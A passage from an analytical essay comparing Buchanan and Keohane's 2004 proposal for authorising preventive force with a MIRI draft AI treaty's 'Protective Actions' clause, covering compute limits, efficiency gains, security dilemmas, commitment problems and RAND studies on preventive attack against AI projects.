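The penalty for opponents is the most unusual part, because at present a state with a veto loses nothing if it blocks action against a danger that turns out to be real. But the penalty would be hard to apply. If nobody attacks, the commission has no site to inspect, and ten years without incident could mean either that the danger was imaginary or that the suspect changed its mind. A state may also oppose an attack for good reasons and still turn out to be wrong about the danger. It would be fairer to penalise only false statements of fact, and Buchanan and Keohane tie the penalties partly to the accuracy of states' earlier statements.

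A powerful state might promise to pay for a mistaken attack and then refuse. To prevent this, the attacker could place assets in escrow with a third party until the review is over. The United States and Iran used such an arrangement in 1981 to settle the hostage crisis. For example, A could deposit 20 billion dollars with a bank in a neutral country, and the bank would pay B if the building turned out to be used for weather forecasting. This would discourage A from attacking on weak evidence. It would do less to restrain a government that believed its survival was at stake, because losing 20 billion dollars would seem minor by comparison.

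An attacker with a permanent seat might also veto the commission's report. Buchanan and Keohane, adapting an idea from the lawyer Thomas Franck, suggest that the Council decide in advance to treat votes on the commission's members, report and penalties as procedural. Procedural votes pass with nine of the fifteen members, and no state can veto them. But under a practice dating from 1945, a permanent member can veto the decision that a question is procedural. All five permanent members would therefore have to accept the rule before they knew which of them it would hurt.

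Even with these gaps, the scheme is much stricter than the Charter. Article 51 requires a state that acts in self-defence to report to the Council immediately, but the state writes the report itself and faces no set penalty if other states find it unconvincing.

### Objections to the 2004 proposal

Buchanan and Keohane start from the view that states may sometimes use force to stop massive violations of basic human rights that are already happening. They think the same rights can sometimes justify acting earlier, provided that institutions guard against error and abuse. Steven Lee disputed this argument in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005). Good procedures can only make it less likely that the attacker is wrong about the danger. They cannot answer Walzer's objection that a preventive war kills people who have so far threatened nobody.

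Applied to AI, this argument fits the fear of lost control better than the fear of dominance. A system that killed millions of people would plainly violate their rights, but if A objects only that B is about to become stronger, the commission would have no rights violation to look for.

The fallback is harder to defend. The political scientist Inis Claude compared the veto to "a fuse in an electrical circuit", because he thought the Council was safer if it could not act when the great powers were in sharp conflict. If a coalition of democracies approved an attack on B after B had vetoed it, the coalition would bypass that protection when the conflict was sharpest. *Authorising humanitarian intervention* gives two more reasons to keep to existing multilateral procedures. They discourage rebels from provoking atrocities in the hope of a rescue, and states increasingly have to follow them if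 they want others to share the cost of rebuilding. The funding of two wars against Iraq supports the point about cost. Buchanan and Keohane note that other countries paid about 80 per cent of the bill for the 1991 war, which the Council had approved, while the United States was paying more than 80 per cent for the one that began in 2003.

By 2011 Buchanan and Keohane had turned against a democratic coalition, at least for humanitarian intervention. They expected Russia and China to see it as a military alliance against them, and they feared it would damage cooperation on trade and climate change. Aidan Hehir, in *A Response to "Precommitment Regimes for Intervention"* (2011), agreed that other states would not see the coalition as legitimate. The problem would be worse for AI, because China is one of the two states that any serious agreement has to include.

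### Contracts for rescue

They proposed "precommitment regimes" in place of the coalition. A democratic government would sign a contract allowing chosen democracies to intervene on its territory if it could not control an outbreak of violence, such as a military coup. These guarantors would act only if the Security Council had not. The Council could cancel a contract it considered dangerous by a procedural vote of nine members.

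This contract differs from what A and B would need in two important ways. First, it would take effect only after violence or the threat of it. Buchanan and Keohane ruled out "creeping authoritarianism" as a trigger because people would disagree about when a government had become undemocratic. Automated AI research also arrives gradually, so by the same reasoning it would be a poor trigger for force. Second, a legitimate government could revoke its contract at will, since most states would consider an irrevocable contract incompatible with sovereignty. Only people who had seized power unlawfully could not revoke it. A wants permission to act against the government that signs, which this contract protects.

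Governments have been wary of agreeing in advance even to intervention meant to protect their own democracies. Long and Friedman, in *The Promise of Precommitment in Democracy and Human Rights*, describe an early proposal from 1945 and 1946 by Uruguay's foreign minister, Eduardo Rodríguez Larreta. He wanted the American republics to act together against any government among them that crushed democracy or human rights. Most of the other republics rejected the proposal.

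Hehir made three objections to the 2011 proposal. One was that it would almost never apply, because nearly all the worst atrocities since the Cold War had happened in non-democracies such as Rwanda and Sudan. That is true of genocide, but the contracts are also meant to deter coups, which are much more common. Of 67 constitutional changes of leadership in Africa between 1960 and 2005, between 21 and 31 per cent led to an attempted military coup within four years.

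He also argued that regional organisations already have the power to intervene but mostly lack the will. Buchanan and Keohane accepted that guarantors might go back on their word, but hoped that very clear criteria would make doing so more embarrassing. The African Union's retreat over Burundi gives reason to doubt that embarrassment would be enough.

His last objection was that nobody can say when the Council is wrong not to act. Its members may have had good reasons for holding back, and they will always claim that they did. The power to cancel contracts does not resolve this, because five permanent members might object to an intervention but fail to find nine votes to cancel the contract behind it. If the Council refused to approve an attack on B, A would have the same difficulty telling whether the refusal protected a dangerous project or reflected a sound judgement that the project was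 harmless.

### What the MIRI draft forbids

Scher and colleagues offer their text as an illustration for negotiators to revise, and they call many of its numbers guesses. The main limits are these:

| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | More than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that is older than the treaty | More than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
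| Any training between 10^22 FLOP and the relevant ban | The whole range | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only in a declared facility under monitoring |

Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, so few hobbyists would break the last rule by accident. The researchers calculate that a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The four years in the opening example assume a more precise number format, which the H100 handles at half the speed. States would have 120 days to find, register and gather all larger clusters. The researchers admit that a limit as low as 16 would be hard to enforce.

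Under a definition in Article II, everyone must assume that unauthorised development beyond the training limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. A does not have to prove what B wants the model for. The universities that miscounted their computing by three per cent would therefore fall under the same assumption as an army with a secret site.

### Article XII, clause by clause

Article XII sets out the rules for Protective Actions. It opens by claiming that self-defence under the UN Charter may require pre-emptive action against superintelligence, because the threat would be so large and fast-moving. Few governments accept such a broad reading of the Charter, so the claim would express the parties' view without settling whether such action is lawful.

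The draft lets a party act on "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is doing prohibited work aimed at superintelligence. It does not define "credible" or require a second source. A report from a detection system could easily seem credible even if most of the system's alarms were false.

The same clause covers an actor that "imminently intends" to do prohibited work. It is unclear whether the intention or the work must be imminent. Either way, A could act against a run that had not started. It would be relying on evidence that B meets this test, that the planned activity would break the limits, and that its aim is superintelligence. The assumption in Article II may establish the aim, but it is worded for development already in violation and refers only to the training limits. If A had found undeclared chips but no training, it would have to show the chips' purpose by other means.

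Protective Actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Parties should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A large data centre can pass the limit in days, which makes almost any big training run time-sensitive, so the exception could cover most of the cases the rule is meant for.

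Permitted measures include cyber operations, the seizure of chips, and military action to disable or destroy hardware. The draft does not rank these measures or link each one to a level of evidence, but it does require proportionality, which gives B some grounds to complain if A bombs a site that A could have switched off. Parties must limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which gives the attacker a good deal of discretion.

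**Purpose and public statement.** No party may use preventive action as a pretext for taking territory or resources, changing a regime or pursuing wider military aims. When a party acts, or as soon as security permits, it must publish a statement that names its targets, explains its purpose and promises to stop once stated conditions are met. This is one of the best ideas in the draft, because a statement published at once could help the target state's leaders tell a limited strike from the start of a war. The security exception weakens the rule, since it could delay the statement by a week, which would be too late to help them.

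**Termination.** A must stop when the coalition certifies that the prohibited activity has ended, when B has verifiably given up or destroyed the chips, or when A decides that the threat is over. The weak point is certification. If it requires a decision by a council on which A sits, A could keep acting by refusing to agree.

**No reprisals.** Parties promise not to retaliate for a "measured" Protective Action or treat it as a provocation. The promise covers only actions that meet all the other requirements. If state A acts against state B, B will almost certainly say that A's action did not meet them, and B will have to choose its response before anyone has ruled on the question.

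**Review.** The treaty's Executive Council examines every Protective Action afterwards. If it finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it may order more monitoring, take away AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions against the offender. This list is open-ended but does not mention compensation for the victim.

A state that leaves the treaty must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large clusters or make them unusable. Article XII would still apply to it afterwards, as it would to a state that never joined, although neither would have consented to an attack.

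### Who could stop A

Article XI is meant to slow A down. If A has a concern, it notifies the suspected party, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and provide clarification within 5 days. If the answer does not satisfy A, A may take the matter to the Executive Council. Scher and colleagues took the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows 10 days for a reply. They hope the shorter deadline will persuade parties to wait for a ruling before they act. But Article XII does not require anyone to wait, and they acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

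A's best reason to wait would be the chance of an inspection. Once the Executive Council calls for one, the suspect must let inspectors in within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, though this would not stop anyone from sending a model out over a network. The suspect and the accuser both approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

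The Executive Council can call for an inspection only by consensus. Its first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which again served as the model, makes inspections harder to block. An inspection under the convention goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it within 12 hours, and neither the accusing state nor the accused state can vote.

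The same rule weakens the review of Protective Actions. Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions of the Executive Council, and the draft has no separate rule for findings of abuse. If a review is not a proactive decision, the draft has no voting rule for it at all. On the natural reading, consensus is required, so if the United States disabled a Chinese data centre, it could block a finding that the attack was abusive, and China could block a finding that China had broken the treaty. If Brazil did the same to Argentina and neither had a seat on the Council, the two founders could rule against either of them.

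There is a case for this arrangement. Scher and colleagues say that decision-making has to reflect who holds power in AI, and the two most important members might never join a council that could condemn them. The Soviet Union refused a plan of that kind in 1946. The draft also depends less on challenge inspections than it first appears to, because American and Chinese officials would have continuing access to declared facilities in each other's countries, and both governments would receive everything the treaty's technical body learned. Inspections that require consensus matter mainly for undeclared sites, but those are the sites A and B are most likely to fight over.

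A small amendment, copied from the Chemical Weapons Convention, would help by excluding both the accuser and the accused from votes on inspections and abuse. That would leave nobody to vote on a two-member Executive Council, so the parties would first have to add members or hand these questions to an outside panel.

### Why write it down

Draft treaties on AI can omit the use of force. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a ban on training above a fixed amount of computation, but leaves enforcement to an agency that the parties would still have to negotiate. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, relies on reports and consultation.

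Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty could leave Protective Actions unstated, as similar agreements often do, but they prefer to be explicit for two reasons. Deterrence is central to their plan, and it works better if everyone knows what will follow a violation. Explicit rules also let the parties limit these actions by stating when they are acceptable, what they may be for and when they must end. They add that some leaders may wrongly believe that a recklessly built superintelligence would benefit them, and will be deterred only if force remains available as a last resort.

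The second reason is the better one. States already sabotage and bomb each other's nuclear programmes without such a clause. The researchers cite Stuxnet, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in 2025. If states will act anyway, it is better that they have promised to explain themselves and stop. But written permission can also make force easier to choose, since a government that would have hesitated to bomb a data centre might do so if it could point to Article XII. The cited cases cannot show whether the clause would restrain states more than it encouraged them, because none of the attackers was acting under one like it. The researchers say that precedents show only that a measure is feasible, not that it will work.

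### How a fixed limit ages

If developers learn to train models more efficiently, the same amount of computation produces a more capable model. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. After t years, a training run of C operations produces a model as capable as one that would have taken C × g^t operations at the start.

Scher and colleagues take their assumed threefold yearly gain from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months. Their 95 per cent range of roughly 5 to 14 months is equivalent to a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. The data ended in 2023 and measured how well models predict text, so the estimate may be wrong for newer training methods or for particular dangerous skills. Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the gain had reached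 about fourfold a year. A sixfold gain, just above Ho and colleagues' range, is a reasonable pessimistic case.

| Gain per year | After two years, a run of 10^24 FLOP matches | Time until a run of 10^22 FLOP matches one of 10^24 at signing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | About 3 × 10^24 | About 8 years |
| 3 | 9 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 years |

The right-hand column is more worrying. The treaty allows anyone to train below 10^22 FLOP without approval, and sixteen H100s can do that much computation in a week. If efficiency kept improving threefold each year, after about four years a small company could spend one week on a permitted, unmonitored cluster training a model as good as those the treaty banned when states signed it.

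Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7. A comparable invention could use up nearly two years' worth of safety margin at once, and inspectors might get no warning.

To prevent this, Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and ways to spread training across many small sites. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal. Monitored training runs may use only techniques on an approved list. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters consider this feasible because the leading AI companies employ only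 about 5,000 technical staff. They are less confident about monitoring a handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers.

AI systems may also do such research themselves. In 2025 the researchers judged that existing models were not clearly capable enough for this to matter much, but warned that monitoring would become harder if states waited. This part of the draft may already need rewriting, given the July 2026 letter from employees who believed their companies were close to full automation.

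If efficiency improves anyway, the parties can lower the limits. The treaty's technical body tests models trained within the rules to measure how much ability a given amount of computation now produces. Its director-general may change a limit immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and each member has a veto, so either founder could restore an outdated limit by withholding approval.

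A sudden change could also turn an approved run into a violation. Suppose a company in B is halfway through an approved run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP when the director-general lowers the ban to 5 × 10^23. The draft gives no grace period for runs in progress, so the company could be in breach the next morning without having done anything new. The parties should at least require a warning and a few days to stop before anyone may treat such a run as a violation.

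### One breach under both designs

Suppose B runs 2,000 H100s in the undeclared building. At half their maximum speed, the chips perform about 8.5 × 10^22 operations a day and pass the limit on day 12. B plans to stop at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, on day 47. A and B are both permanent members of the Security Council and founding members of the treaty's Executive Council. The dates for the 2004 proposal assume that each body involved acts unusually fast.

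| Day | Under the MIRI draft | Under the 2004 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B starts an unreported run and is already in breach | B breaks no rule, because the proposal contains none about AI |
| 3 | The engineer comes forward; A notifies B and the Executive Council | A signs its contract and puts money in escrow |
| 5 | B has acknowledged the message | A presents its evidence to the Security Council |
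| 8 | B says that the building forecasts the weather, then blocks an inspection | B vetoes A's request; A turns to the coalition of democracies |
| 10 | A stops the run by a cyber operation and publishes its statement | Members of the coalition question A |
| 12 | The run has stopped at about 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP | The run passes 10^24 FLOP |
| 16 | A blocks any finding that it acted wrongly | The coalition approves; A carries out the same cyber operation |
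| 60 | Nobody has ruled on either state's conduct | The impartial commission asks to enter the building |

The two designs differ from the first day in what A has to prove. Under the MIRI draft, A needs evidence of prohibited work, and the treaty supplies much of the rest of its case. Under the 2004 proposal, A must persuade other states that the run threatens serious harm, and it would struggle to do so because the limit is only a safety margin. A's lawyers would have to argue that a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP might lead to a catastrophe, and B's lawyers could point out that DeepSeek-R1 used about as much compute without causing one.

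By day 10, A acts on its own judgement under one design but needs other states' approval under the other. The MIRI draft is six days faster and stops the run before it violates the ban, so A has to rely on the words "imminently intends" or argue that an unreported run already violates the training limits.

If B had no seat on the treaty's Executive Council, the United States and China could order an inspection on day 8. Inspectors would enter the building on day 9, when the run had reached about 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Against most countries, the MIRI draft therefore offers a quick way to establish the facts without an attack.

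Now suppose B was telling the truth and the chips were forecasting the weather. B would still have broken the treaty by keeping 2,000 AI chips in an undeclared building. Under the MIRI draft, A's right to act depends on whether its evidence was credible, so A could have been entitled to stop the work even though it was wrong about what the chips were doing. A could also block any finding by the Executive Council that the operation was unnecessary or badly targeted. Under the 2004 proposal, the commission could award B the money in escrow.

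The commission would first need to see the building. After an invasion like the one in Iraq, the attacker controls the country and can let investigators in, but after a cyber operation against a nuclear power, only B can do so. B would have strong reason to admit the commission if it were innocent and would probably refuse if it were guilty, so a refusal would count against it, though not conclusively, since the building might also hold military secrets.

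Both procedures also warn B that A suspects it. In the example, B has a week's notice under the MIRI draft and at least eleven days under the 2004 proposal, during which it could copy the half-trained model and continue training it elsewhere. Under the MIRI draft, A could avoid this by calling the case time-sensitive and skipping the notice, but B would then learn of A's suspicion only when A attacked.

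## How uncertainty about intent weakens an agreement

Suppose A and B settle every factual question about the building, and agree that the chips were training a model and that the run passed 10^24 FLOP. They could still disagree about what the breach means. A does not know why B broke the limit or what B will do with the model, and B does not know whether A cares about the limit or only wants an excuse to attack. Neither knows whether the other will keep its promises once one of them is much stronger.

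### Why B crossed the limit

B may want to dominate A, or it may be afraid of A. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained why outsiders struggle to tell these motives apart. A security dilemma exists when the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. If B trains a larger model because it suspects A of cheating, A sees only the larger model and may start a training run of its own. B then takes A's run as proof that it was right to worry, and both governments can end up in a race that neither wanted.

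Jervis described the resulting policy problem in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Some officials expect a rival to exploit any weakness, so they want to answer a breach firmly. Others expect a spiral, in which firmness alarms a rival that broke the rules out of fear. Firmness and concessions can each be disastrous with the wrong opponent. Concessions encouraged Hitler in the 1930s, while the mobilisations of July 1914 are the usual example of a spiral, though historians still argue about them. Measuring B's training run more accurately would not tell A which kind of opponent it faces.

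Rendall and colleagues worry that the United States may be misreading China in this way. They find little in China's public statements or behaviour to suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks that people and companies linked to the United States created nearly all of the story that China is racing. If American leaders act on that story, China may start racing in response. Public behaviour is limited evidence, since a government with a secret project would also avoid talking about it, and this kind of doubt feeds a security dilemma.

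### What B will do with the model

Even if A knew why B had trained the model, it would not know how B would use it. Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attack had the advantage and states could not tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, and mildest when defence had the advantage and they could. A fort is fairly reassuring to other states because it can't be used to invade them. An AI model that finds security flaws is less reassuring, because B could use it to repair its own networks or to break into A's.

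Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe similarly argue that military and civilian AI are so closely mixed that inspectors could tell them apart only by seeing a state's military and economic secrets. Their essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognisable, for instance with watermarks or distinct hardware. This might help with an AI system built into a weapon, but it would help much less with a general-purpose model, which B could both sell to hospitals and use for military research.

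B's intentions may also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. B's present leaders might honestly plan to use the model only for medicine, but then lose office or want more once they can have it. Even a spy in B's cabinet could not report such a change in advance, because nobody would have decided on it yet.

### Whether A is using the trigger as a pretext

B has to worry about A's motives too, because A holds much of the evidence and may gain by exaggerating it. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why states fight even though war is destructive and some settlement should leave both sides better off. Part of his answer is that each state knows things the other doesn't, such as how strong it is and how hard it would fight, and has reasons to misrepresent them. A's intelligence raises the same problem. A would announce that its satellites had found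 a prohibited run if it believed they had, but it might also do so to cripple a competitor. B knows this, so A may fail to convince B even when it is telling the truth.

Japan abused a right of this kind in 1931. It claimed a treaty right to keep troops in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, to guard a railway it controlled. On 18 September Japanese officers set off a small explosion on the line near Mukden, blamed Chinese soldiers and began to occupy the region. A League of Nations commission under Lord Lytton reported about a year later that the operations that night had not been legitimate self-defence, but it did not rule out that officers on the spot had believed they were defending themselves. By then Japan had set up a puppet state in Manchuria.

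Because A and B set their limit well below the point where they expect danger, minor breaches will sometimes happen, and A could use any of them as an excuse without having to stage one. B could look for signs of bad faith, such as A ignoring the same breach by an ally or attacking sites unrelated to the run. But most of these signs would appear only after A had acted, so a review would come too late, as Lytton's did.

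### Whether either side will keep its word

The last doubt remains even if both states are honest and know everything about each other. Fearon calls it a commitment problem. A state may sincerely make a promise today that it will have no reason to keep once it becomes stronger.

This can cause a war. For example, suppose A and B divide something worth 100 this year and again next year. If they fight, each side loses 10 and the winner takes everything from then on. A would have a 70% chance of winning this year but only 20% next year, when B's new AI will be running.

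1. If A fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130.
2. If A waits and fights next year, it can expect only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 from that year. So B will have no reason to offer it more than 10.
3. Even if B gives A everything this year, A can therefore expect no more than 100 + 10 = 110 from peace.
4. So A attacks now.

Both would prefer a deal in which A got 66 each year to war. A would get 132 in total, and B would get 68 instead of the 50 it would get from war. But next year B could cut A's share to 10, and A knows this. Fearon argues that A may go to war because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack by B.

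A trigger agreement is supposed to stop B before the balance of power shifts, but it can also shift the balance itself. If B shuts down its largest projects while A keeps working just under the limit with better engineers, B becomes the state that has to trust a stronger rival. Its permission for A to use force would then look even more dangerous than it did when B signed.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), object that large shifts in power result from states' own decisions. B has to decide to build the new capability, and A can threaten to attack if it does. If attacking would harm A less than the shift would, and A could see everything B did, the threat would deter B and there would be no war. In their theory, preventive war happens because states can arm in secret. When A gets only unreliable signals, B will sometimes risk building in secret, and A will sometimes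 attack on suspicion. Some of those attacks will hit a state that never armed. Debs and Monteiro see the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a mistake of this kind.

Their theory strongly supports inspections, which reduce both the temptation to cheat and the risk of a mistaken attack. But it assumes that the shift in power results from a government's decision to invest. If a company in B discovered a much cheaper way to train models, B could become far stronger without its government having decided to pursue this, and A would have had no decision to deter.

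### A simple rule for acting

A rough calculation shows how much these doubts matter. Suppose A uses force whenever

s × q × L > C

where s is the chance that the action stops B's project, q is the chance that B would otherwise use its model against A, L is the loss A would then suffer, and C is the cost of acting. The values here are invented. If s = 0.5, L = 100 and C = 20, A acts when q is above 20 / (0.5 × 100), which is 0.4.

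Suppose two allied governments, or two groups of ministers in A, consider the same breach. One group thinks B is mostly frightened and puts q at 0.2, so acting would prevent an expected loss of 10 but cause a loss of 20. The other thinks B wants to dominate and puts q at 0.6, so acting would prevent an expected loss of 30. They agree on every fact about the building and on the losses an attack would cause, but one group finds the attack reckless and the other finds it necessary. There is no record of how states behave once they have such models, so neither group can prove the other wrong.

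B might also lose control of its model without meaning any harm. Suppose an accident that would hurt A just as badly has a 0.3 chance of happening, whether or not B is hostile. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − (1 − q) × (1 − 0.3).

| Chance of hostile use (q) | Expected saving, hostile use only | Combined risk with accidents | Expected saving, both dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5: A waits | 0.37 | 18.5: A waits |
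| 0.2 | 10: A waits | 0.44 | 22: A acts |
| 0.6 | 30: A acts | 0.72 | 36: A acts |

At q = 0.2, A now uses force even though it thinks B is probably not hostile, because the fear of accidents has lowered the threshold for q from 0.4 to about 0.14. Such a rule does not meet Walzer's requirement of manifest intent. Friendly behavior by B would do little to keep A from using force, because A would be acting on its doubts about B's engineering.

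The result is also sensitive to its assumptions. If the chance of an accident were 0.2 instead of 0.3, the combined risk would be 0.36 and A would wait. Experts disagree about this chance by far more than 0.1. The two dangers may also not be independent, since a government in a hurry to dominate may be careless. If every project that would end in hostile use would also end in an accident, the combined risk would be only 0.3, and A would again wait.

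The rule ignores the fact that an accident would hurt B as well. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game-theory models to study the race and finds that including shared dangers, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

### What the rule leaves out

The most serious omission is retaliation. Suppose there is a 5% chance that A's action starts a war in which A loses another 100. That adds 5 to the expected loss from acting and raises the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5, so A no longer acts at a combined risk of 0.44. If A would lose 400 in the war, the threshold rises to 0.8. A small chance of nuclear war can therefore affect A's decision more than uncertainty about B's intentions does.

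The rule also treats q as fixed, but an attack may make B more hostile. For the ministers who put q at 0.6, A's expected loss is 60 if it does nothing. If A attacks, it loses 20 from the attack itself and still has a 50% chance of failing, so its expected loss is 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 50, which is slightly better. But if a failed attack raised the chance of hostile use to 0.9, the expected loss would be 20 + 0.5 × 90 = 65, and A would have done better to wait. Iraq's secret programme after the raid on Osirak suggests that this is a real possibility.

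B can also adapt to the rule before A acts. Suppose B is peaceful and A puts the combined risk at 0.44, high enough for it to attack. B moves its chips into several bunkers, which cuts A's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.3. The move alarms A, which raises q from 0.2 to 0.5 and the combined risk to 0.65. A now considers B more dangerous, but it no longer attacks because its expected saving has fallen from 22 to 19.5. However, if A sees the bunkers under construction, it may attack before they are finished.

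The rule also leaves out two considerations that favour waiting. It compares force only with doing nothing, although A could impose sanctions or ask for a visit. It also assumes that B really has the project. If an alarm has a 30% chance of being true, the expected saving, counting only hostile use, falls from 30 to 9 even for the more fearful ministers.

### How likely leaders are to attack

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash studied this question in a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They take no position on whether AGI, or roughly human-level AI, will arrive, and examine what would follow politically if it did.

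The study's framework has four variables. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes them from the published version:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well different preventive measures would work
- what those measures would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable

These match the terms in the simple rule fairly closely. The expected shift affects L, and the next two variables correspond to s and C. The last is close to q but broader, because it also includes the fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands without fighting, as in Fearon's example.

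*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This may be partly because a state with a monopoly has seen what AGI can do and may be able to use it in the attack, while a state that is behind would have to attack a stronger opponent based on a forecast of what AGI could do.

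If the study's second finding is right, the greater danger is that a leading state will use the trigger to keep others from catching up. B's worry about a pretext would then be most reasonable when A was ahead. Supporters of triggers usually imagine a different case, in which a frightened state stops a reckless leading state.

Clark reports that, in the study, an attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. If AI spread slowly through the economy and armed forces, other states would have time to catch up. Clark concludes that experts who convince governments that AI will transform the world may also make those governments more willing to attack.

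A RAND exercise offers some support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, and that carrying it out would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Somebody might have questioned the evidence during those procedures. However, an exercise can't show what real leaders would do with lives at stake.

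Rendall and colleagues broadly accept that there are reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race could help turn a crisis there into a war even if no one had planned to attack a data centre.

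In the essays from RAND and Perry World House, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about where the danger comes from. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the uncertain one before AGI arrives, when states are most likely to misjudge each other, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is the problem, because competitors skip safety work to stay ahead. If Kreps is right, an agreement that slows AI could prolong the dangerous period unless inspections also made it less uncertain. That is possible, but a race of the kind Brundage describes is unlikely to stay open.

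In the same collection, Fearon, who doubts that a state could disarm a nuclear rival, adds that no state could test such an attack beforehand. Leaders who believed him would have much less reason to attack. Karl Mueller answers that stability depends on what leaders believe, and they may believe such an attack could succeed. He sorts the ways to avert an attack into protecting the target, threatening retaliation and reassuring the state that might attack.

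### Demonstrating restraint

Patell and Guest's paper is about reassurance. The United States could promise not to threaten other states' survival even if it intended to break that promise, so Patell and Guest look for signals that a state planning to dominate others would be unwilling to send.

Many costly gestures fail this test. If the United States spent a fortune to prove its good faith, an aggressive US government would spend the same amount, because it has even more to gain from avoiding an attack until its AI is ready. A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but only if it is at least as large as the gain from breaking it. If domination were worth 500 to an aggressive government, a loss of reputation worth 50 would not restrain it. Voters might not punish their leaders for deceiving an adversary, and other countries might be too weak to do so.

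For the near term, Patell and Guest suggest several modest measures:

- writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that define how American AI models should behave
- giving Congress more oversight of secret AI weapons programmes
- requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike
- appointing officials with a record of restraint

They consider each measure too weak alone but hope that several together would help. Some could backfire. For example, new rules for AI weapons might persuade China that such weapons are coming soon.

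Patell and Guest's stronger ideas are much more speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. It could also build weapons that cannot fire until an enemy has attacked. A rival would still have to verify that the United States had no ordinary weapons or hidden chips elsewhere, which is about as hard as verifying the original limit. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the United States is very unlikely to accept such measures today.

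The best argument for restraint is that partial success can be enough. In the simple rule, A attacks when q is 0.45 and waits when it is 0.35, so B could prevent a war by making A slightly less suspicious. But restraint can ease only A's fear of hostile use, not its fear of an accident.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours restraint and reassurance over threats of preventive war, and adds resilience to its recommendations. The preventive-attack study likewise recommends spreading AI development across hardened and redundant data centres, so that an attack would achieve less. That would lower s without requiring rivals to trust each other. But a project spread across many protected sites is also harder to inspect, and Debs and Monteiro's theory suggests that states attack by mistake when they can't see what a rival is building.

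### Triggers that name conduct

A and B could avoid arguing about intent by leaving it out of the trigger. The trigger would be something B does, such as exceeding the limit or expelling inspectors, whatever its reasons. The MIRI draft goes furthest, because it requires everyone to assume that unauthorised training beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence.

When the trigger is a specific act, engineers don't have to judge a government's motives. The accusing state also has less room to invent a hostile plan, since it has to point to that act. Such a trigger covers accidents too, which a test based on hostile intent would miss.

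But A still has to decide whether to use its permission, and it will consider B's intentions when it does. Ministers who put q at 0.2 would probably overlook a small breach, while those who put it at 0.6 would not. If A forgives one country and attacks another for the same breach, the second country will conclude that the limit was never the real reason for the attack. Punishing every breach alike would avoid this, but it would be harsh on the universities that miscounted their computing use.

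Letting conduct alone justify inspections and sanctions, but not force, would only postpone the argument about intent until states were deciding whether to use force, when a mistake would do the most harm. It also wouldn't solve the commitment problem, because identifying a breach clearly gives the stronger state no new reason to respect the agreement.

### Talking directly

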